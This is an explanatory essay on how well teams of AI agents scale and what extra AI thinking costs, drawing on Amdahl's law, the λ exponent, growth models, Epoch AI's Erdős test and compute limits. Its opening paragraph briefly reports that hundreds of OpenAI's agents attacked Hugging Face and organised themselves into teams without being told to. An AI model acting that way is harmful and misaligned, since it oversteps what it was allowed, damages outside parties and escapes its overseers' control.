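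OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Noam Brown says the improvement came mainly from more general and powerful models, and hasn't explained what else changed. The agents can now organise themselves to suit the task, whereas earlier systems had fixed roles and a strict hierarchy. They can also do this when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and divided themselves into teams without being told to.

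Even so, Noam Brown said of the Navier–Stokes proof that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He mainly credited the very powerful model OpenAI had trained. The Euler result gives his view some support, since a group of nearly 100 agents solved a famous problem with less than 1% of the larger run's agent-hours. The puzzle games support it too. Five copies of Sonnet 4.6 working together completed 8% of them, while Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds at them easily.

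But a team can contribute little to the ideas and still make the result possible. Understanding AI suggests that Noam Brown may mean a single copy of the model would probably have found the proof eventually. At 41 tokens a second, one copy would take about 100 years to write the agents' 130 billion tokens. If 99% of that writing was unnecessary, the copy would still need about a year and would have to keep track of its work across 1,300 context windows of a million tokens each. That would depend on its memory, which remains a weak point for agents on long tasks.

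Nobody has tested how many of the agents were needed. Noam Brown said he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't made the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

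## How fast the gains shrink as agents are added

Simple arithmetic puts some limits on what extra agents can do. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and for 5 of those hours each step needs the result of the one before. A hundred workers can finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, but the sequence still takes 5 hours, so they finish the whole job in 5.95 hours, about 17 times as fast as one worker. Even a million workers would need just over 5 hours, and no number of workers could finish the job more than 20 times as fast as one.

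If s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and n is the number of workers, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

As workers are added, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ s but never exceeds it, where s is the fraction of the work that is sequential. The limit is 100 times if that fraction is 1%, and 5 times if it is 20%.

Faster agents raise this limit because they also finish the sequential steps sooner. The limit applies only to a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, and the sequential part may not grow as the problem does. In the mouse brain study, for example, twice as many agents could have covered twice as many genes in about the same time, as long as combining the reports didn't take much longer.

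### Coordination costs

Amdahl's law is optimistic about the rest of the work. It assumes that the workers divide it perfectly and never repeat each other's work or stop to talk. Suppose that in the 100-hour job, each worker added to the team costs everyone 6 minutes of extra coordination. The time in hours is then:

5 + 95 ÷ n + 0.1 × n

The fastest team has about 31 workers and finishes in 11 hours. A team of 100 takes 16 hours, and a team of 1,000 takes 105, longer than one worker would take alone. If better tools cut the coordination time each worker adds to a quarter, the best team size doubles to about 62, and the job takes 8 hours.

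In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in teams of agents that build applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, so beyond eight, doubling the team more than doubled total token use. Token use measures cost, so a team of eight wasn't necessarily the fastest or the one that produced the best software.

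*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a Google-led study, found that a team's effectiveness depended on whether its way of coordinating suited the structure of the task, and that a poor match made performance worse. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents coordinating without one, and a mixture. It covered 260 combinations of models, arrangements and tasks, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and amount of computation the same so that differences in the results would come from the arrangement.

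Fifty company reports can go to 50 agents, with a coordinator to compare their summaries, but splitting up one long calculation only adds messages, which use up computation that the task needs. Better models raised average scores under all five arrangements, so a developer with a badly organised team may gain as much from using a stronger model as from reorganising the agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell products in which a lead agent can start other agents, give each of them part of a task and assemble the results. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, compared such teams with single agents on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one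 of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

The other three results don't rule out a modest gain from teams, because a small test can miss one. But a buyer paying up to five times as much would want an obvious gain. Vals AI suggests that buyers also consider giving a single agent more reasoning effort.

### The parallelizability exponent

It would be useful to have one number for how well work divides among agents. Economists who study research use an exponent, λ:

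speed = (number of workers)^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many agents finish in half the time, and if it is 0, extra agents make no difference. At 0.5, 100 agents work 10 times as fast as one, and at 0.7, about 25 times as fast. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because values below 1 mean that workers get in each other's way or do the same work twice.

A value below 1 also means that a team uses more labour in total than one worker would:

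total labour = (number of workers)^(1 − λ)

At a λ of 0.5, 100 agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent would take, but use ten times as many agent-hours. At 0.7, they use four times as many agent-hours as one agent. The extra agent-hours are often worthwhile when the result is urgent but not when it can wait.

Toby Ord, whose half-life model of agents appeared earlier, has estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI, in line with economists' estimates for teams of people. OpenAI sells this kind of teamwork as a Sol setting called "ultra". It calls ultra the model's highest-capability setting, but says the purpose is to finish complex tasks faster.

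To estimate λ, a researcher can compare how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result:

λ = log(how many times as fast) ÷ log(how many times as many agents)

If four agents finish twice as fast as one, λ is 0.5. If they finish 2.6 times as fast, it is 0.7. A few lucky runs could account for the difference, but the two values lead to very different predictions for large teams. The table shows each team's predicted speed relative to a single agent, with the earlier example of Amdahl's law for comparison.

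| Number of agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | just under 20 |

With a constant λ, the gains also grow without limit as agents are added, so it is risky to apply a value from small teams to much larger ones. Suppose a job follows Amdahl's law and 5% of the work must be done in sequence. A researcher who compared one agent with ten would get a λ of 0.84 and might conclude that the work divides very well. Comparing 100 agents with 1,000 would give 0.07.

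With that caution, Ord's range can be used to estimate roughly whether OpenAI needed 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem. By that range, 1,000 agents would have taken 3.2 to 5 times as long, or about 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours, and used about a third to half as many agent-hours. This is only an illustration, because it applies a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to a stronger model. But it fits Noam Brown's guess that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, given an extra week or two.

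λ could also change. Understanding AI suggests that it may rise as companies get better at training agents to work together. It may already be higher for long tasks where agents can check their progress, because Park and colleagues found that teams helped most there.

### Speed or ability

A larger team may reach an answer sooner without being able to solve harder problems. A researcher can test for this by giving a smaller team more time and seeing whether it catches up.

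Anthropic tested teams of different sizes with Claude Opus 5.5 and published the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came when the number of agents rose from one to ten, and gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

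Above 10 agents, adding more mostly made Anthropic's teams faster. How much faster depends on how long the smaller teams took. If 10 agents needed 20 hours to match what 100 did in 2, the larger team wasted no effort and λ was 1 over that range. If they needed about 10 hours, λ was 0.7, and if they needed a little over 6, it was 0.5.

Teams of 10 and 30 agents caught up, but that doesn't show whether a single agent would, and the gain was largest between one agent and ten. A single agent might only need more time, or it might keep returning to the same bad idea until its context window filled up. Park and colleagues' puzzle games gave some evidence of a real difference in ability, since extra moves didn't let a single agent finish a game that some teams completed, but this was only one game, played by an older model. A test can also hide a difference in ability if all the teams score close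 to the maximum.

Speed can sometimes lead to greater ability, because agents that run experiments on how to train AI may make the next model smarter, even though they don't get smarter themselves. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown doesn't expect teams to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, though he doesn't rule out three times. Any effect at Anthropic has been smaller so far. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company can attribute to AI. It also describes the model as far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a fully automated team would be.

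### Naam's ladder of returns

Naam argues that the evidence on large teams supports speed much more than ability. He ranks the possible returns from adding agents on what he calls a ladder, starting with the most generous:

- Super-linear: doubling the agents more than doubles the output.
- Linear: doubling the agents doubles the output, as it can when the jobs are independent.
- Power law with an exponent below 1: doubling the output takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1.
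- Logarithmic: each doubling of the agents adds the same amount of output as the last.
- Sub-logarithmic: each doubling adds less than the last, and the total may level off.

He places the clearest results from larger teams on the last two rungs. If that's right, even millions or billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless somebody finds a much better way to divide the work. He thinks parallel agents can help search through many possible settings for an AI system but seem much less useful for finding new concepts. He also says the experiments are imperfect and too few.

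Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, near the bottom of the ladder. But this doesn't measure λ, because AI experiments need computers to run on as well as someone to design them, and more tokens don't provide more computers. The agents may also have spent many of the tokens on improving each experiment or on work other than experiments.

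Test scores are also hard to interpret, because they can rise logarithmically even when agents divide the work perfectly. Suppose a model scores 40% after an hour of work and gains 10 points each time the amount of work grows tenfold. If agents could share the work with no waste, 10 agents would score 50% after an hour and 100 would score 60%, the same as one agent working for 10 or 100 hours. The returns look logarithmic even though λ is 1, because the remaining questions are harder. With a λ of 0.5, 10 agents would do 3.2 hours' worth of useful work in an hour and score 45%.

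The score shows how many more problems a bigger team solves, and by that measure Naam's pessimism may be justified even if the agents cooperate perfectly. Comparing the team with a smaller one that has more time shows how much faster the bigger team works.

### The returns in growth models

Several models of AI progress assume much larger returns from extra agents. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, though each improvement in software is harder to find than the last. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume even larger returns in a 2026 paper. According to Naam, doubling the effective research labour in their model makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast from the same starting level. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, which means super-linear returns.

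Naam compares the different views at 100 agents and at a billion. The table shows the output calculated from each assumption at those two sizes. Under the logarithmic assumption, the first doubling of agents doubles the output, and each later doubling adds the same amount as the first.

| Assumption | Output of 100 agents, compared with one | Output of a billion agents, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
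| Chan and colleagues | about 570 times | over 2 trillion times |
| Eth and Davidson | 100 times | 1 billion times |
| Ord's range for GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 to 25 times | 32,000 to 2 million times |
| Logarithmic returns | about 8 times | about 31 times |

The rows don't all measure the same output. Ord's figure measures how much sooner a task is finished, while Chan and colleagues' measures how fast software improves. "Effective" labour can include better researchers as well as more of them. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap between 31 and 2 trillion.

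The case for strong returns comes partly from history. A simple version of the usual growth model is:

growth rate of software quality = constant × (research labour)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When growth is steady, software quality grows λ ÷ β times as fast as research labour, so economists can estimate this ratio from past growth rates. If labour doubled while quality quadrupled, λ would be twice β.

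If AI does all the research, better software could let the same computers run more AI researchers. If research labour grows in proportion to software quality, then software quality grows at a rate that depends on its current level raised to the power λ − β. When λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so growth keeps accelerating. This is the "intelligence explosion" that some forecasters expect.

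However, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from historical data. A λ of 1.2 with a β of 0.6 would produce the same steady growth as a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.3. Ord's low estimate of λ therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, and fast progress in the past doesn't show that λ is high. Logarithmic returns would rule out an explosion in this model, as Naam argues, because research output would grow too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty. He tentatively estimates that the present feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

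For someone who wants a team of agents to solve one particular problem, λ matters more than the ratio, because adding agents helps only as far as they can divide that problem among themselves.

### Trammell's ceiling

The growth models also assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right. He starts by noting that a company with twice as many workers and factories can always make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery have little more than one team would have.

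He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. But a model with a constant λ above zero implies that enough engineers could double it in that time.

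Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do it at the same time and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once, and so would software that coordinates agents. In his model:

effective research = the smaller of the research available and the research that people or agents can usefully do at once

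If a company has 10,000 agents but can coordinate only 1,000, the other 9,000 add nothing until it finds a better way to organise them. Finding one is itself a research problem, and progress on it is also limited.

AI research has two main sources of such a ceiling. First, training a model involves long chains of computation in which each step needs the last, so more chips allow more training runs at once but don't make each run proportionally faster. Second, researchers have to choose different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine them. They couldn't avoid this by building every possible model and keeping the best one, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions.

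Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling a lot at first, because new copies of an agent start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. But their similarity is also a drawback. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make agents more varied than a human team, though today's copies are much less varied.

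Growth after that first jump depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual growth models still hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than the technology they are working on, a slower explosion still follows. If coordination improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

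Trammell argues convincingly that a ceiling exists, but he doesn't show where it is. A limit of 1,000 agents would already matter, while a limit of a trillion wouldn't matter for a long time. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than poor coordination has, and he still expects automated research to produce an explosion, though he doesn't claim to know when. Naam is more pessimistic about today's agents, but he allows that better ways of dividing the work could change his conclusion.

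### An experiment that could separate these views

Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each group makes. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. This is a good choice because agents can measure each improvement and the training runs are short.

Suppose researchers ran groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, all starting from the same program. Each tenfold increase in agents would make progress about 10 times as fast under Eth and Davidson's assumption, about 24 times as fast under Chan and colleagues' assumption, and 3 to 5 times as fast under Ord's range. If Trammell's ceiling were low enough, progress would stop speeding up at some group size, and better coordination tools would raise that size. If Naam is right, each tenfold increase would add about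 as much progress as the last, or less.

A large group would soon use up the easy improvements, so its progress would slow even if the agents cooperated perfectly. Trammell warns that an experiment has to separate this effect from the efficiency lost by working in parallel. Researchers could time how long each group takes to reach the same few targets, and let the small groups run for much longer. If ten agents reached a target that one agent couldn't reach in far more than ten times as long, that would be evidence that teams add ability as well as speed.

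The result would also depend on whether larger groups got more computers for their experiments. If 1,000 agents had to share the machines that one agent used, they would spend most of their time waiting, and the slowdown would largely reflect a shortage of machines. Running the test once with a fixed number of machines and once with a number that grew with the group would show how much of the slowdown came from coordination.

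A test with 1,000 agents still couldn't show what a million would do, because the gains might stop anywhere in between. It would also be expensive, and better models could make its results out of date. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure the limits on teams matter much while models are improving so quickly. But a company choosing between running more copies of a model and training a better one needs to know how much the copies would add.

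## What extra thinking costs, and who decides how much to spend

In practice, a person or a company limits the spending on an AI system's thinking, and the system has at most some choice about how to use what they allow. People often describe AI systems as scaling their own thinking, but a system can't simply add more computers when it meets a hard problem.

### Who sets the budget

The simplest way to control spending is to cap it. When Epoch AI tested models on open mathematics problems this year, it allowed $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and its software stopped the attempt when either limit was reached. For many models, programmers can also choose an effort level, such as low, high or maximum, which changes how long the model tends to reason.

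A developer can instead leave the choice to software. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that examines each request and sends it to either a quick model or one that reasons at length. A reasoning model also varies its effort within a setting, because it controls when it stops reasoning and answers.

An agent that can start other agents has more control. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test by Epoch AI in which the model could hand work to other agents and check how much money and time it had left. It could choose between one long line of reasoning and several shorter ones, but it couldn't raise the cap. Agents like this need a shared cap because their numbers can grow quickly. If every new agent starts two more, the tenth round alone adds 1,024.

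### When more computation is worth its cost

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. They treated a computation as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. The benefit comes from making a better decision, so a system should keep computing only while:

expected gain from a better decision > cost of the computation

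Suppose a company expects to save $1,000 with supplier A and $900 with supplier B. For $30, a model can study B's offer in more depth. There is a 20% chance it will find that B would save $1,400, and an 80% chance it will find that B would save only $775. The company would switch to B in the first case and stay with A in the second:

expected saving after the study = 0.2 × $1,400 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $1,080

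The study costs $30 and adds $80 on average, so it's worth doing. Suppose it favours A, and a second $30 study would have only a 5% chance of showing that B saves $1,400 after all, which is $400 more than A. The second study would add 5% of $400, or $20, on average, so the company should stop. If the savings were 100 times as large, the second study would add $2,000 on average, and the company should pay for it.

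The right amount of thinking therefore depends partly on the stakes, which the user usually has more information about than the model. A router that receives only a calculation has no way to determine whether it's for a student's homework or a bridge. The right amount also depends on how likely more thinking is to change the answer, which the model may be able to estimate better than the user.

Estimating these values takes computation too, so Russell and Wefald proposed shortcuts, such as judging each step on its own. This can make a system stop too early when no single step would change the decision but several together would. Proofs are an extreme case, because even most of a proof may be worth very little until someone finds the rest.

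Failed attempts also help show whether to continue. Suppose half of a set of problems are within a model's reach, and a $300 attempt solves those half the time. A first attempt at any problem then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the problem is more likely to be out of reach, so the second attempt has only a 17% chance, the third 10% and the fourth about 6%. The expected cost per solution rises from $1,200 for first attempts to $5,400 for fourth attempts, so someone who values a solution at $4,000 should stop after three failures.

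### How well models judge difficulty

Reasoning models write more on harder problems, but not always enough to stay accurate, and they sometimes reason too long about easy ones. Routers can also fail. The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its router had been broken for part of the previous day, which made the model seem much less capable.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives an idea of what better judgement would be worth. The study tested an agent on five repair jobs from real software projects, with eleven versions of the instructions and several effort levels. On four of the jobs, the agent nearly always succeeded at every level, so more effort mostly added cost. The exception was the version of one of those jobs that used the original bug report as its instructions, where the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort.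 The ten more structured versions of the same job had a combined success rate of 99.6%, so clearer instructions helped about as much as more thinking.

The researchers chose the effort levels themselves, so their results don't show whether the agent could have recognised the one case that needed more effort. Five jobs are also too few to show how common such cases are.

If answers can be checked reliably, nobody has to predict how hard each job will be. Suppose low effort costs $1 and solves 80% of jobs, while high effort costs $5 and solves them all. Using high effort every time costs $5 per job, while a router that always chose the right level would average $1.80. A user who tried low effort first and repeated only the failures at high effort would average $2. Without a check, the user wouldn't know which jobs to repeat, so the router's accuracy would matter much more.

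### The price of an open problem

Epoch AI's mathematics test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), is unusually good evidence on cost because it counts failures as well as successes. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without help from people.

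Five models each attempted every problem once. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, which cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours of working time each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Astra could exceed the $300 cap because OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices. The software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 solution to a third problem. But they couldn't correct for the effect of showing the model the wrong balance. Its budget tool showed about $140 left when it had spent $300, and it might have paced itself differently with the right figure.

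The estimated cost per solution was about $10,000, because about 3% of the $300 attempts succeeded. The run solved three problems and cost roughly $37,000 at the true prices, or about $12,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
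|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same total. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

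It is hard to choose a spending cap in advance. One solution to problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as another, even though the same model found both. A strict $300 cap would have ruled out every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571. But larger budgets often produced no solution. The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts accounted for about $4,600 of that, and the cheapest solutions to the five problems, one for each, cost less than $1,600 in total. Reporting only those five solutions would make the work look more than 100 times cheaper than it was.

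Announcements of AI results often don't explain what a quoted cost covers. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens "needed to find solutions" would cost roughly $2,000. The quote doesn't specify whether that figure includes failed attempts or problems the model never solved.

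Epoch AI's figures may also overstate the cost of finding a proof, because Astra had to write each one in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet include.

Current AI may still be able to solve a problem that went unsolved in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That is at least 12 more than Astra solved in Epoch AI's attempts. The count can't show whether a larger budget, a better model or help from people made the difference.

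### Falling prices and rising bills

Extra thinking can be very wasteful, but its price can fall quickly, as the puzzle on which o3 wrote an encyclopaedia's worth of text shows. In December 2024 OpenAI reported results for an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The model made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and submitted the most common answer. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said his ten-year-old could solve the puzzle in a couple of minutes, and he could probably hire someone online to do it for less than $5.

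*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, at 52 cents per puzzle. That is nearly 6,000 times cheaper, and much less than Ord's $5. But ARC-AGI is a famous test and developers had plenty of time to prepare models for it, so the drop probably overstates how much cheaper reasoning in general has become.

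Ord is concerned that developers increasingly improve models by having them reason longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. A company pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over all its users. If it gets the same improvement from ten times as much inference instead, every use costs ten times as much. In the interview, he imagined a system that does human-level work costing $10,000 an hour instead of $1, which would greatly reduce its effect on the economy at first. He didn't expect such prices to last forever, but he thought how fast they fell would determine how quickly people used the system.

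Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these costs fall fast. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million. The cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

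It also gives reasons for caution. Developers often make small, cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents.

Gundlach and colleagues found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the lowest price for a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on such tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned longer. Both trends can hold because matching an earlier score gets cheaper, while each year's best models cost more to run than the previous year's did when they were new.

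They also found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending: at a fixed cost, scores improved only about half as fast. The link was much weaker for mathematics and programming.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. It compares the list prices of models across the market from January 2025 to July 2026, adjusted for ability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. The models' list prices rose slightly on average, and buyers gained because newer models could do more for a similar price.

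| Source | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest price for a given test score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI | Cost of a given level of ability | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for ability | About 1.7 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the best models on a test | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

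Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the price per token in one case and the price per result in the other. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini but cost a third as much, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. The price per token doesn't reflect the saving from using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew a result on this from an earlier version of the paper. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026. He cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but his data covered too few of the same models to test that estimate.

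Bills can also rise because people are giving models bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is different from spending more on the same task. An agent's costs can grow faster than the length of its work because it reprocesses its earlier text at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 turns writes or receives 100,000 tokens but processes about 5 million. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed. Discounts for repeated text reduce the effect on cost. In the study of repair jobs at low effort, previously processed text made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost.

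In another post, Redwood Research estimates that a leading model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks it completes half the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen as models have improved. If a person would charge $1,000, an attempt costs about $30 and a success about $60, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. This estimate is a good reason to doubt that cost alone will stop companies from using agents for ordinary work. But it doesn't explain the rising costs Gundlach and colleagues measured, because their test questions stayed the same.

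Whether prices fall faster than use rises therefore depends on what someone wants to buy. A company with a routine job that today's models can do will probably pay much less for it next year. Someone who wants the best available model to work on an unsolved problem will probably pay more, and if the problem is a disease, waiting for the price to fall could leave patients without a treatment for longer.

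### Chips and power

The supply of chips limits how much extra thinking AI systems can do, however much someone is willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the world's AI computing power equaled about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies also need this computing power to train new models and serve ordinary users.

For AI agents, memory can be as scarce as raw computing power. The chips have to hold both the model and a working record of each agent's context, which grows as the agent reads and writes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models.

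OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of that memory went to similar runs:

33 million to 171 million agents ÷ 10,000 agents per problem = 3,300 to 17,100 problems at once

About 100 runs of 88 hours fit into a year, one after another. If 1% of the capacity went to such problems, it would allow about 3,300 to 17,000 runs a year. That is far more than the number of famous open problems in mathematics, but it isn't many for a world in which every hospital, company and government department has its own hard questions. A problem that needed a million agents would use 100 times as much capacity.

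Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, but that demand for chips still exceeded supply. Goldman Sachs forecasts that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year (Quartz, 2026). That is slower than the recent growth in capacity, but it is only a bank's projection, and longer contexts could make each token more expensive to produce.

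The chips also need electricity. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20 million of them would need up to 14 gigawatts, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips use less power for the same computation, but cooling and other equipment add to the total. A company that already has the chips may still have to wait years for a power station or a connection to the grid.

Epoch AI expects that, if recent trends continue, computing power will soon run short, especially for agents with long contexts. It thinks this would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, though efficiency gains should let those smaller models quickly match today's best. Anyone who wanted thousands of agents to work on an open problem would then have to outbid companies with more immediately profitable uses for the same computing power.

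## Problems limited by data, experiments and chance

More chips help only when progress on a problem is limited by the amount of thinking done on it. Progress may instead be limited by a lack of measurements, experiments or time, or it may depend on events that nobody can predict. What Amodei calls the marginal return to intelligence can therefore be large for one problem and close to zero for another.

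Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and people spend two of those years thinking and the other eight waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond. Thinking ten times as fast would cut the project to 8.2 years. Thinking a million times as fast would cut it to about eight years, which is only about ten weeks less.

### What else can be scarce

Amodei lists five things that can hold a problem back when intelligence is plentiful:

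- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals develop at their own pace, and each experiment often has to wait for the result of the last.
- Data: in biology he thinks the shortage is more of quality than of quantity. He once collected measurements of proteins that didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
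- Human constraints: laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many quick solutions.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He thinks only physical laws are absolute limits. Over time, intelligence could help build instruments that collect missing data, improve the clinical trial system, or find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

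Amodei is optimistic about biology despite these limits. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or mRNA vaccines. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that a tiny number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, and that they often came from small projects that few others thought promising. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

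This is decent evidence that good ideas are scarce in biology, but it has other explanations. A scientist who has made one discovery finds it easier to get money, equipment and good students for the next. And a list of small projects that succeeded is little guide to how many similar ones failed. Amodei himself quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought progress depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order."

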